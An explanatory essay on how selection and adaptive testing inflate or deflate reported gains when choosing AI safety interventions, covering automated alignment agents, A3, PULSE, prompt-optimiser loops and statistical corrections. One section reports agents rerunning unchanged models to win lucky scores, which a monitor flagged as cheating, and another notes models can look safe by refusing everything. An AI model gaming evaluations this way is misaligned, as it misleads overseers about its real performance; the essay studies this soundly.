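Four designs from 2026 differ on these points. Two use AI agents to search for ways to make a model safer. Chen and colleagues built one, a system of automated researchers, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released the other, an agent called A3, in March. The other two designs are tools for finding the best of many models with fewer tests. Zouhar and colleagues developed one for translation systems, and Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) present the other, PULSE, in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*.

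| Design | Measures the same candidate again? | Good scores lead to | Pools all tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | no, and the rules forbid it | new variants | nothing to pool |
| Zhang and colleagues | no | new settings | nothing to pool |
| Zouhar and colleagues | yes | more tests | yes |
| Tolochinsky and colleagues | yes | more tests | yes, in a running average |

The two safety systems do not meet the first condition. The tools that meet all three have so far ranked models on translation and general ability.

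### The automated researchers

Chen and colleagues worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of everything the team had tried. It proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored it. The result and the code went on the leaderboard so that the other agents could build on them. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

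Each kind of misbehaviour has three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the leaderboard measures the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes. It ranks methods by the geometric mean of these shares (the k-th root of the product of k shares), so a method's total is zero if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve on. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per kind of misbehaviour, and the winning methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking).

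The benchmarks average about 200 questions, so chance can affect scores substantially. If the original model passes 50% of a benchmark and the trained model passes 70%, the method closes 40% of the gap to 100%. The standard error of the 70% score is 3.2 points. Since the gap is 50 points wide, the standard error of the percentage closed is 6.5 points. With four such benchmarks, the geometric mean has a standard error of about 3.2 points.

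Luck affects the total more when the score on one benchmark is low. The winning method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its total, a geometric mean of three benchmarks, was 26%, which implies that it closed only about 8% of the gap on the third. If that benchmark had 200 questions and a baseline of 50%, seven more safe answers would have raised the total to about 32%.

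A geometric mean of noisy scores is also slightly too low on average, however the tests are allocated. In the example with four benchmarks, this lowers the score by only about 0.4 points. But a method that truly closes 5% of the gap on one benchmark would show no improvement there about a quarter of the time, which would make its total score zero however well it did on the others. The agents would probably then stop testing it, and a useful method would keep its score of zero.

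### Variants instead of retests

When a method scores well on the leaderboard, agents copy its code, change something and submit the result as a new entry instead of testing the same method again. Each entry normally has one score from one trained model, so the number of tests per entry doesn't depend on the results and the downward bias doesn't arise.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the winner's curse makes the best of their roughly 150 methods look better than it is. If all the methods were equally good, a standard error of 3.2 points would overstate the winner's performance by 8.6 points. The actual overstatement must be smaller, because the methods differed in quality and because they were all tested on the same questions, so some of the luck affected all of them equally.

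Extending a method can produce the opposite error from retesting it. Suppose an agent makes ten small changes to a leading method, none of which has a real effect. The ten new entries are ten measurements of the same effect, and their average would be an excellent estimate of it. But the leaderboard puts the highest entry at the top, and with the same standard error, that entry is about 5 points too high.

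Some agents reran the same model unchanged in the hope of a higher score, which counts as cherry-picking under the rules. A second monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and found 39 cases, of which 26 were reruns of this kind. One agent described rerunning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None became the reported method.

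Rerunning a promising method is also the first step towards the downward bias. If the evaluator had allowed reruns and averaged the scores, methods that agents reran because they looked good would have met all three conditions. The ban on reruns prevents both errors, but it also prevents anyone from finding out how much of a leader's score was luck.

Comparing whole families of methods could still bring back the downward bias. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning (training a model on example answers) to preference optimisation (training it on pairs of better and worse answers) once the latter did better. In repeated runs on jailbreaks, a single family typically made up about nine-tenths of the entries by the second half. A family whose early results were poor therefore has few later entries to correct them.

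Suppose two families of methods are equally good, scores within each have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the agents try five methods from each before continuing with only the family that has the higher average. The abandoned family's average will be 2.5 points too low, on average. In practice its disadvantage will look larger, because the family they kept also benefits from what the agents learn later.

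### Which results escape the selection

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour hidden from the agents. The top method on every leaderboard beat the original model on the corresponding held-out benchmark. The held-out score wasn't used to choose the top method, so the winner's curse doesn't affect this result.

They then used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. Because they chose that method by its held-out score, that score is also biased upward. With three equally good candidates, it would be 0.85 standard errors too high on average.

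The last test was Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and grades the worst thing the tested model does, from 1 (safe) to 10. Nobody used Petri scores to choose methods in these runs. The selected methods scored better than the original models for almost every kind of misbehaviour and length of conversation. Chen and colleagues also retrained larger models with the same methods, up to 4.7 times the original size, and the gains persisted. A lucky training run on the small model could not explain the gains in the larger models, because those were trained separately.

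For two kinds of misbehaviour, they ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods from different places on the leaderboard:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle method brought nearly all of the improvement. The winner did no better than the middle method on deception, though the margins of error, about 0.6 points each, leave room for a small difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop measuring anything useful beyond a certain level, that the small models may have reached their limit, or that further gains may be getting steadily smaller without stopping. Luck would add to any of these effects, because it raises scores at the top of a leaderboard more than those in the middle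 and does not carry over to a fresh audit.

Petri is an independent test only when its scores aren't used to select among attempts. In a further experiment, the agents had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by raising its Petri score. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Only the 65% was picked for being the highest of many scores, so the true difference is probably a little more than 7 percentage points.

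Two larger runs, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, show a similar problem with side effects. A model can look safe by refusing everything, so the evaluator rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. Both winners only just passed. In the 72-billion run, 12 rejected models outscored the winner, and all 12 had failed this check. The highest-scoring model that passed won, which gave an advantage to models whose measured refusals were low by chance. The winners therefore probably refuse harmless requests a little more often than the audit showed.

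### Agents against human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and compared them with the agents' methods. They trained each human idea with three random seeds. They don't report how many seeds they used for the agents' methods. However, an agent submitted one model per iteration, and the only method they print in full lists a single seed, 42.

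This lets luck inflate the best agent score more than the best human score. If the human scores are averages over the three seeds, the best of four equally good human ideas would score about 0.6 standard errors too high by luck, compared with 2.65 for the best of 150 agent methods. This hardly matters on jailbreaks, where the best agent method closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. On sycophancy they closed 26% and 12%, and luck could account for several points of the difference. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct anyway, mainly because the humans had no chance to revise their ideas.

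Anthropic's summary of the study also includes a result for repeated runs. The reported run closed 82% of the gap for deception, and the average over several runs was 85%, so the reported run was not unusually lucky. But each run's score is that of the winner picked from its own leaderboard, and averaging these scores does not remove the winner's curse. Anthropic compares the 85% with 20% for the human researchers, which is the average of all six ideas they proposed for deception rather than the score of the one that would be picked.

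The choice of models to repair may also add to the measured gains. For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues chose the usable model with the most room to improve, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean. This effect is probably small, because a model that does badly on particular questions before training will tend to do badly on the same questions afterwards. It would be larger on new questions.

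### A3

A3 starts from a single example of bad behaviour. One agent writes hypotheses about which kinds of request provoke it and, for each hypothesis, generates 20 harmful requests and 20 similar but harmless ones. A second agent then trains the model repeatedly, changing the learning rate, the mix of training data and other settings after seeing the results of earlier attempts. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 attempts for each of three problems: sycophancy, political bias, and jailbreaks that combine several tricks in one request.

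As with the automated researchers, a promising attempt leads to another with slightly different settings. Each trained model is a separate candidate, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe pooling repeated tests. They looked for settings that brought the failure rate below 5% with few unnecessary refusals and little loss of ability.

Judging from the numbers of hypotheses and requests, the validation set had roughly 200 harmful requests. With a set that size, if all 30 settings had a true failure rate of 5%, the lowest measured rate would average about 2% by chance. A3 also had more chances to score well by luck than the main alternative, a random mix of training data that Zhang and colleagues tried in only five versions with fixed settings. This may explain some of A3's lead on the validation set.

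They therefore also report results on hypotheses absent from the training and validation data. On these, the failure rate for sycophancy was 5.3%, just above the target. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, training reduced the rate from 68% to 42%, with a margin of about 2.5 points on each figure. These results are much better evidence of a gain than the best validation score.

The first agent's search also affects the baseline. The agent is given the model's failure rate for each earlier hypothesis, and each new hypothesis changes at most two things about an existing one. The requests therefore tend to concentrate where the original model is weak, and failure rates can drop much more on them than in ordinary use.

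### Tools that do test the leaders again

Zouhar and colleagues' method has all three features, which none of the safety systems combines. Graders first score every translation system on five items. They then grade systems drawn at random, each with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With 15 systems, the top-ranked system gets about 30% of the remaining grading and the last gets 2%. Each system's score is the plain average of all its grades.

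Zouhar and colleagues simulated dynamic sampling on 37 past contests. Ranking accuracy, when weighted most heavily towards the top places, rose from 0.924 under equal allocation to 0.951. When all places counted equally, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.892 to 0.885, because the method collects so few evaluations for the lower ranks. The organisers of WMT, a yearly translation competition, used dynamic sampling for their human evaluation in 2026.

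Systems with higher averages get more grading, so the covariance identity implies that a system chosen in advance will tend to score too low. This bias is limited because all systems translate the items in the same order. An unusually hard item lowers every system's score and hardly changes the ranking, so only luck specific to one system can affect how the grading is allocated.

The paper discusses a different kind of bias in averages, in which systems with few grades look too good if the easiest items come first. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by estimating how hard each item is and predicting the missing grades. That removes the effect of differences in difficulty, but a system whose first few grades were low by chance keeps its low estimate.

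They did notice the same asymmetry in another quantity. One rule they tried assigns more grading to pairs of systems that are hard to tell apart, as measured partly by the p-value, the probability of seeing such a large difference between two equally good systems. When a pair has a low p-value by chance, the rule stops grading it, so the p-value can't rise again and some differences look more certain than they are.

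PULSE can choose among many more candidates. In one experiment, Tolochinsky and colleagues used it to search for the best of about 2,200 language models. Every model first answered 64 questions. The algorithm then repeatedly gave 64 more questions to the model with the highest upper confidence bound, until it had collected another 400,000 answers. To save tests, PULSE also predicts how each model would do on questions it hasn't answered, using the fact that similar models tend to get the same questions right. In the tests, it needed up to 46% fewer answers than an ordinary bandit algorithm to find the best model 95% of the time.

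Wrong predictions could distort the scores, so each new batch of answers also corrects them. Tolochinsky and colleagues prove that the estimate from each batch is unbiased, given everything that happened before it. A model's final score is the average of its batch estimates.

That last step can reintroduce the downward bias, because the number of batches depends on the results. The covariance identity holds for these batches as it does for single tests, so the bias is negative when better estimates lead to more batches.

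Such a bias doesn't contradict the paper's guarantees, which concern the chance of a large error and the chance of finding the best model. Good predictions should also reduce the bias, since they make each estimate depend less on luck.

With plain averages, a model that passes half its questions has a standard error of 6.25 points after the first 64 questions. If there were only one further round, its score would be at most 2.5 points too low on average. By the end, the leader may have answered most of a 12,000-question benchmark, which would make its score on that benchmark nearly exact.

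A safety team could use either tool on its interventions, and Zouhar and colleagues recommend theirs for choosing between versions of a model during development. The losers' scores would then tend to be too low and the winner's published score too high, though only slightly, because the winner is tested so many times.

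## How much do scores overstate gains when test items are reused?

Tools that retest leading candidates, such as PULSE, use new test items each time. Many developers have only one set of items and run every candidate on it. Retesting on the same items does much less to correct for luck in early scores.

### Item error and output error

In the running example, C's first 100 tests showed a gain of 14 points instead of 10, and 300 more tests on new items brought its average down to about 11. Suppose the developer had rerun the first 100 items three times instead. If the model always answers an item the same way, each rerun would show 14 points again and the average would stay at 14.

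Repeating the same test items reduces output error, which comes from the model's random choice of words, but not item error, which comes from the choice of items. Testing on new items reduces both.

Let a be the share of the variance that comes from item error. After n first tests and m repeats on the same items, the part of the early error that remains is, on average,

a + (1 − a) × n/(n + m),

compared with n/(n + m) for new items. Repeats pull lucky scores back less than new items do, so the downward bias shrinks to 1 − a of its former size, and the winner keeps more of its luck. For the four equal interventions, with independent errors, the biases become:

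| The leader's 300 further tests | Winner's pooled average | Intervention named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| New items | +1.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Same items, a = 50% | +2.9 points | −0.4 points |
| Same items, a = 85% | +4.2 points | −0.1 points |
| Same items, a = 100% | +4.7 points | 0 |

The covariance identity doesn't hold when test items are reused. It requires each new test to match the true rate on average, whatever the earlier results were, but a model that has passed an item once will probably pass it again.

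For some tests, a is close to 1. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the makers of A3) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,001 multiple-choice law questions, asking each one ten times with each of five prompts. Only 11.6% of prompt-question pairs produced both right and wrong answers. If the model gets about a third of law questions like these right, output error can account for at most about 15% of the variance. That share is probably larger in long conversations or agent tasks, where one early choice of words can change everything that follows.

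### Loops that keep whatever scores better

The overstatement can grow when the same test items are used for a series of choices. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this in systems that propose changes to themselves, test them, and keep the best one if it beats the current version.

In Hu and Tang's main experiments, a small Qwen model rewrites its own instructions, starting from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model gets the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. Hu and Tang score these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stays the same throughout. They also score instructions on 600 held-out items that aren't used for selection. They call the selection-set score minus the held-out accuracy the "inflation".

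The tasks were TREC, which sorts questions into 50 types, Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang wrote down their design and hypotheses before the first run, and took the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They did write the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished. Each figure below is an average over eight runs:

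| Model size and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. Each item in a set of that size is worth 6.25 points, so two or three lucky items are enough to produce this gap. With 256 items, the gap was between 1 and 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. In the Banking77 loops with 16 items, selection scores rose steadily by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

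The larger set led to better instructions on TREC but not detectably better ones on GSM8K. A poor selection set can therefore exaggerate the gain and lead to worse changes being chosen, though the exaggeration is much more consistent in these experiments.

The overstatement is large partly because most proposals made things worse. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every proposal on the held-out items, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation improved on the current instruction. A harmful change is accepted only when measurement error makes it look helpful. Suppose a change truly makes a model 4.6 points worse, and the measured difference has a standard error of 4.6 points. The developer will see an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the change will appear to gain 2.4 points on average, an overstatement of 7.0 points.

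Hu and Tang could predict the average overstatement for changes accepted in the first generation, before any item had been reused. With 16 items, these changes looked 9.1 points better than they were, close to the predicted 9.0. With 64 items, the overstatement was 3.2 points, compared with a predicted 3.8. The predictions were much less accurate for single tasks. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, the overstatement was 12.9 points, compared with a predicted 7.0, though the measured figure is based on only four changes.

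A natural safeguard is to pick the best proposal on half of the items and accept it only if it also wins on the other half. The loops that did this with 16 items still ended with scores inflated by 10 to 18 points. The second half is unused when the first proposal is tested, but the loop reuses it in every generation, so it soon helps select lucky changes too. This rule and the other stricter ones that Hu and Tang tried did not reliably produce better instructions over whole runs.

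### Competent starts and prompt optimisers

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve. With the newer model Qwen3.5-4B, the first rewrite produced roughly the whole gain, which was 37 to 39 points on TREC. Product developers usually start from a better instruction, so Hu and Tang restarted the loop from a competent one that the model had written in an earlier run.

They also studied two published prompt optimisers, which are programs that search for better instructions. GEPA revises instructions after examining mistakes, and MIPROv2 searches among a fixed set of proposals. Both return the candidate with the best score on a validation set that they use throughout the search. The table compares the gain on the selection or validation items with the gain on the 600 held-out items:

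| Search | Task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent start | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, competent start | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
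| GEPA, one-sentence start | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, strong start | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

For loops that started from a competent instruction and used 16 items, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy had actually changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. These are averages over only four runs. Hu and Tang added four more runs after seeing the results, and over all eight, the reported gains were too high by 16.3 points on TREC and 11.5 on Banking77. With 256 items, they were too high by about 1.5 points on both tasks.

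In the row for GEPA with 256 items on TREC, the reported gain is lower than the held-out gain. GEPA had found only three candidates by that stage, so there was little selection to raise its score. When GEPA ran for longer, the reported gain was 1.9 points below the held-out gain, with a standard error of 2.2, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Longer searches increased the overstatement when the validation set was small. With 16 items on TREC, running GEPA for a little over twice as long raised the reported gain from 38.8 to 45.0 points, while the held-out gain stayed at about 19. But GEPA's held-out gains were no worse with 16 items than with 256, probably because scoring each candidate on fewer items let it try many more candidates. A small validation set could therefore be a reasonable choice for the search even if its scores greatly overstate the gain. The paper that introduced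 GEPA reports results on separate test sets, so this overstatement doesn't apply to its published gains.

### Searching harder than a rival

Even when a developer makes only one choice, having more candidates inflates the best score more. Zhang and colleagues simulated equally good candidates taking a test of 500 items. The best score was 1.5 points too high with 3 candidates, 3.1 with 10 and 4.0 with 50. If the candidates' errors had been independent, the best of 50 would have scored about 4.9 points too high. The actual figure was lower partly because all candidates faced the same items, so their errors were correlated.

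They then compared two equally good systems. When each system's score was the best of 3 candidates, the first system won about half the time, as it should. When the first system's score was the best of 50 and the second's was still the best of 3, the first won 94% of the time. In the same way, two laboratories with equally effective safety methods could get different reputations because one tried more variants.

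Ordinary error bars don't show this overstatement. In a related simulation with 50 equal candidates, the usual 95% confidence interval around the best score contained the true value only 49% of the time. The rest of the time, the whole interval was above the true value.

The paper's experiments with real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions, and the winning prompt scored 1 to 3 points above their reference value on average. That reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, so much of the difference is the gap between the best prompt and a typical one. The winning prompt's score was only 0.22 points above a target for that prompt alone. This second figure probably understates the winner's curse, because it is calculated as if scores on the full pool of questions were the true scores, which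 leaves out luck in which questions the pool contained.

### What carries over to safety tests

None of these experiments measured safety. They used classification, multiple-choice and mathematics questions with known answers, and some programming tasks, and they changed the model's instructions or settings rather than its training. The overstatements they found therefore can't be assumed to be the same size in tests of blackmail or jailbreaks.

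The mechanism should carry over whatever the items are about, because it depends on how many items there are, how many candidates compete and how often the same items are used to choose between them. The automated alignment researchers used benchmarks averaging about 200 questions, closer to the 256-item loops than to the 16-item ones. They also tried up to 221 methods per kind of misbehaviour, whereas Hu and Tang's main experiments tried at most 80 rewrites per loop.

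Some differences would make the overstatement smaller in safety tests. Failure rates near zero vary less, so a 3% failure rate on 100 items has a standard error of only 1.7 points. If most proposed interventions really help, fewer of the accepted ones will have been accepted by luck. Other differences would make the overstatement larger. Hu and Tang kept output error low by having the model always choose its most likely next word, and they expect a larger winner's curse where random outputs add errors specific to each candidate. Their held-out items also came from the same datasets as the selection items, while a safety developer wants to know about situations that may be quite different.

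New items remove luck in the choice of items, but not an error that the selection and the final measurement share. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decision rules. All but two used a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under the new rule. Such a rule tends to choose options that one model overrates, and a second model fitted to separate data may overrate the same ones. In a simulation of matching refugees to cities, where no rule could beat random assignment, this method still showed gains of around 60%. Similarly, if an AI grader mistakes evasive answers for safe ones, a developer who uses it both to pick an intervention and to test that intervention on new items will overstate the gain both times.

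### When the baseline is a past winner

Reused scores can also make later gains look too small. Suppose the developer adopts B after the first 100 tests because it had the lowest failure rate of the four interventions. B's true failure rate is 30%, but the winner's curse makes its recorded rate 25.3% on average. The developer later tests a new intervention, E, whose true failure rate is 25%. E's measured improvement over B's recorded rate averages 0.3 percentage points, while its true improvement is 5 points.

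This understatement can occur even if nobody tests promising interventions more. It offsets an earlier overstatement, since the reported gains of 14.7 points for B and 0.3 for E add up to the true total of 15. But a reader who sees only the report on E will think E hardly helped. The developer may also reject E, because it beats B's recorded rate of 25.3% only 53% of the time, whereas it would beat B's true rate 88% of the time.

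Hu and Tang suggest that something similar happens inside their loops, and call it lock-in. The current instruction won earlier rounds partly because it happens to suit the selection items. A new version that is just as good in general, but suits those items less well, scores lower. Every new version must therefore be better by enough to make up for the current instruction's luck. The margin needed is smaller if new versions also suit those items, which is plausible because they are rewrites of the current one.

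Their results fit this hypothesis. The table shows the current instruction's inflation relative to the starting instruction's, and the average overstatement of changes that replaced an earlier winner. The last column shows their model's prediction if every generation had new items.

| Selection items | Inflation, generations 1–3 | Inflation, generations 11–20 | Overstatement of later changes | Predicted with new items |
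|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 13.6 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Later changes were overstated by about half as much as the model predicted for new items. They were still overstated because the loop accepts only changes that appear to be improvements, and this selection outweighed the effect of the inflated baseline. Any understated changes would have to be among those the loop rejected.

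It is unclear whether the loops missed many real improvements. In the runs that scored every proposal on the held-out items, the share of proposals that looked better on the selection items fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in the last ten. The share that scored better on the held-out items fell only to 16%, which suggests that the loops did miss many. But nearly all of these apparent improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out comparison, so many may not have been real.

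Lock-in might even help when most proposals are harmful. In a small experiment on TREC with 64 selection items, Hu and Tang compared loops that reused the items with loops that drew new ones in every generation. The loops with new items accepted about twice as many changes, but their final held-out gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for the loops that reused items. The experiment can't show that lock-in caused the difference, because it covered a single setting with three runs of each kind, and the loops with new items also had fewer valid proposals to choose from.

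## How can a report correct for both biases?

In the running example, both biases come from pooling the two rounds of tests, so the developer can correct them without extra tests by reporting each round's score separately. Every intervention had 100 tests in the first round regardless of its results, so the first-round scores are unbiased for a laboratory that named its intervention in advance. The developer ran the 300 later tests after picking the leader, so the score from those tests is unbiased for anyone who will use the winner.

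The cost is some precision. The table includes the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and so counts bias and chance error together:

| Score | Reader | Bias | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 tests | named the intervention in advance | 0 | 4.6 points |
| All its tests, pooled | named the intervention in advance | −0.9 | 3.8 points |
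| 300 later tests | will use the winner | 0 | 2.6 points |
| All 400 tests, pooled | will use the winner | +1.2 | 2.4 points |

In a single study, the pooled scores are usually a little closer to the truth than the unbiased scores, despite their bias. Robertson and colleagues describe the same trade-off in clinical trials, where unbiased estimates tend to be less precise. A reader who averages many studies has more reason to prefer the unbiased scores.

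Correcting only the winner's score cannot remove the bias for both readers. An intervention named in advance loses in three out of four studies, and its score is 1.6 points too low when it loses. For its average across all studies to be correct, its score would have to be 4.7 points too high when it wins, as it was after the first round. One set of scores can be unbiased for both readers only if the developer also raises the losers' scores, which requires information from outside each loser's own tests.

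### Fresh tests

The simplest remedy is to run the baseline model and the chosen intervention on items not used in the search, and to report the difference between their failure rates. This removes the winner's curse, whether it came from picking among interventions, keeping the best run or reusing items. It also removes any luck in the recorded baseline, but it leaves the scores of the interventions that were not chosen unchanged.

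Hu and Tang tried this on their self-improvement loops with 16 selection items. After 19 generations of rewriting, they scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 unused items. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop uses to score candidates. The average overstatement disappeared, and the root-mean-square error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

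An error of 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain in those loops. When both versions answer the same items, only the items on which their results differ add chance error, and the standard error of the gain is roughly

√(share of items that differ/number of items).

If a fifth of the items differ, the standard error is 5.6 points with 64 items and 2 points with 500.

With a fixed budget, each fresh test saved for the report also leaves one fewer for choosing an intervention. When the two interventions with true failure rates of 25% and 30% get 100 tests each, a developer who uses all the tests to choose picks the worse one in 21% of studies. Using half the tests to choose and saving the rest for the report raises this to 29%, which lowers the average true gain by another 0.4 points.

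Berman and colleagues also examined cross-fitting, which uses one half of the tests to choose an intervention and the other half to measure its effect, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Every test therefore contributes to the measurement. But in this example the two halves would lead to different choices in about 41% of studies, and the average would then describe neither intervention.

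A developer using a bandit algorithm can set aside fresh tests for the report. Each time the algorithm picks an intervention, the developer runs two tests, gives the algorithm only the first result and keeps the second for the reported average. That average is unbiased for an intervention named in advance, and also for the winner if the developer picks it from the first results alone. Nie and colleagues simulated this in runs of 8 to 40 tests. With the total number of tests held fixed, the mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than for plain averages, because the estimates used only half of the results.

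### Many splits of one pool

The result from a single split depends on which items land in which half, so SIREN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose for reporting results after prompt tuning, averages the results from ten random splits. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and runs all of them on a pool of unused items. For each split, the method randomly divides the pool in half and turns the scores on one half into weights, giving better candidates more weight. It then applies these weights to the scores on the other half. The confidence interval for the average accounts for chance variation in both the weights and the scores, and can be calculated without repeating the search.

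Zhang and colleagues compared reporting methods in 176 combinations of model, subject, tuning method and budget, divided into four groups. SIREN's average error was between −0.2 and +0.1 points in every group. Reporting the best score on the whole pool gave errors of +1.0 to +3.1 points, and a single split gave −0.4 to +1.7.

This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value follows SIREN's own weighting rule. At the setting in these experiments, that rule gives better candidates only slightly more weight. For example, two candidates that pass 70% and 75% of the items get weights of 49% and 51%. The result is close to the plain average of the shortlist, so it suits a reader who wants to know how well this type of intervention works.

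A developer who will release one model needs a rule that puts nearly all the weight on the best candidate. The theory behind SIREN's confidence intervals requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores, and they don't if the rule just picks the candidate with the highest score. In simulations of near-ties, 95% intervals under this highest-score rule contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, compared with about 94% to 96% under a rule with smoothly changing weights.

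### Weighting by the chance of a test

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for unequal chances of entering a sample, in which someone with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. Bowden and Trippa apply this idea, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, to adaptive trials. The method requires a record of the probability with which the rule assigned each test.

Number the tests in a study from 1 to n, across all interventions. For a given intervention, let δ be 1 if test i goes to it and 0 otherwise, let y be the result, and let π be the probability, given all earlier results, that test i goes to it. The estimate is

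(1/n) × the sum of δy/π over all n tests.

The rule settles π before test i takes place, and the intervention's true pass rate p doesn't depend on what happened earlier. The expected value of each term is therefore

π × (p/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = p.

Each term has an average value of p, so the estimate does too, however strongly the rule reacted to earlier results. This removes the downward bias for an intervention chosen in advance. Picking the highest of several such estimates would still produce a winner's curse.

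The trouble is the variance. Suppose that the developer in the running example gives the 300 extra tests to the leader with probability 70% and to each other intervention with probability 10%. C isn't leading, and it passes exactly 70% of whatever tests it gets. If C receives the extra tests, each of them counts ten times. Over the 400 tests that C could have had, its estimated pass rate is

(100 × 70% + 300 × 70%/0.1)/400 = 542.5%.

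If C doesn't receive them, the estimate is (100 × 70%)/400 = 17.5%. C receives them one time in ten, so the estimates average exactly 70%, but neither is close enough to 70% to be useful.

A normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which gives C a score of 70% either way. It is slightly biased in small samples, but it always stays between 0% and 100%. In Bowden and Trippa's 25-patient urn trials, its bias was negligible in four of six scenarios and small in the other two, and its mean squared error was about the same as the plain average's.

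It did worse in a simulated 140-patient brain cancer trial with three new treatments. The chance of getting a poor treatment could fall almost to zero, so the rare patient assigned to it late in the trial had a very large weight. The normalised version generally had a larger error than the plain average.

Rao–Blackwellisation is a more thorough correction. Once we know how many tests and passes each intervention had, the order of the results adds no information about the true pass rates. The method therefore calculates the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for every order that could have produced the same totals and averages them, giving more weight to orders that the allocation rule makes more likely. The average is still unbiased, and its variance is never larger than the original estimate's.

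In the brain cancer trial, this version was unbiased and had a smaller error than the normalised version or the plain average. In the urn trials it wasn't worth the effort, since its error was about halfway between those of the other two weighted versions. There are too many orders to list, so Bowden and Trippa sample them by repeatedly swapping two patients. The developer therefore needs a rule precise enough to give the probability of every allocation in any order.

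All three versions also need every intervention to keep some chance of being tested again. Wang and colleagues point out that index algorithms such as UCB1 don't meet this condition, because the same results always lead to the same choice. The chosen option has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0, so every completed test gets a weight of 1 and the normalised version gives the same biased estimate as the plain average. A developer who always retests the leading intervention has the same problem.

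PULSE, the tool for finding the best of many models, picks questions at random and uses probability weights to correct its predicted scores for each question's chance of being drawn. But it picks the next model by a fixed rule, so these weights can't remove the bias from testing good models more.

For index algorithms, a developer can instead use the bias formula to calculate the expected bias and add it back. The size of the correction depends on whether an intervention is behind, tied for best or clearly ahead, which the developer must judge from noisy scores. Wang and colleagues prove that the correction works for tied options when scores follow bell curves and both the spread of scores and the number of ties are known. They leave open how to estimate the spread and the number of ties in practice.

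### Conditioning on the choice

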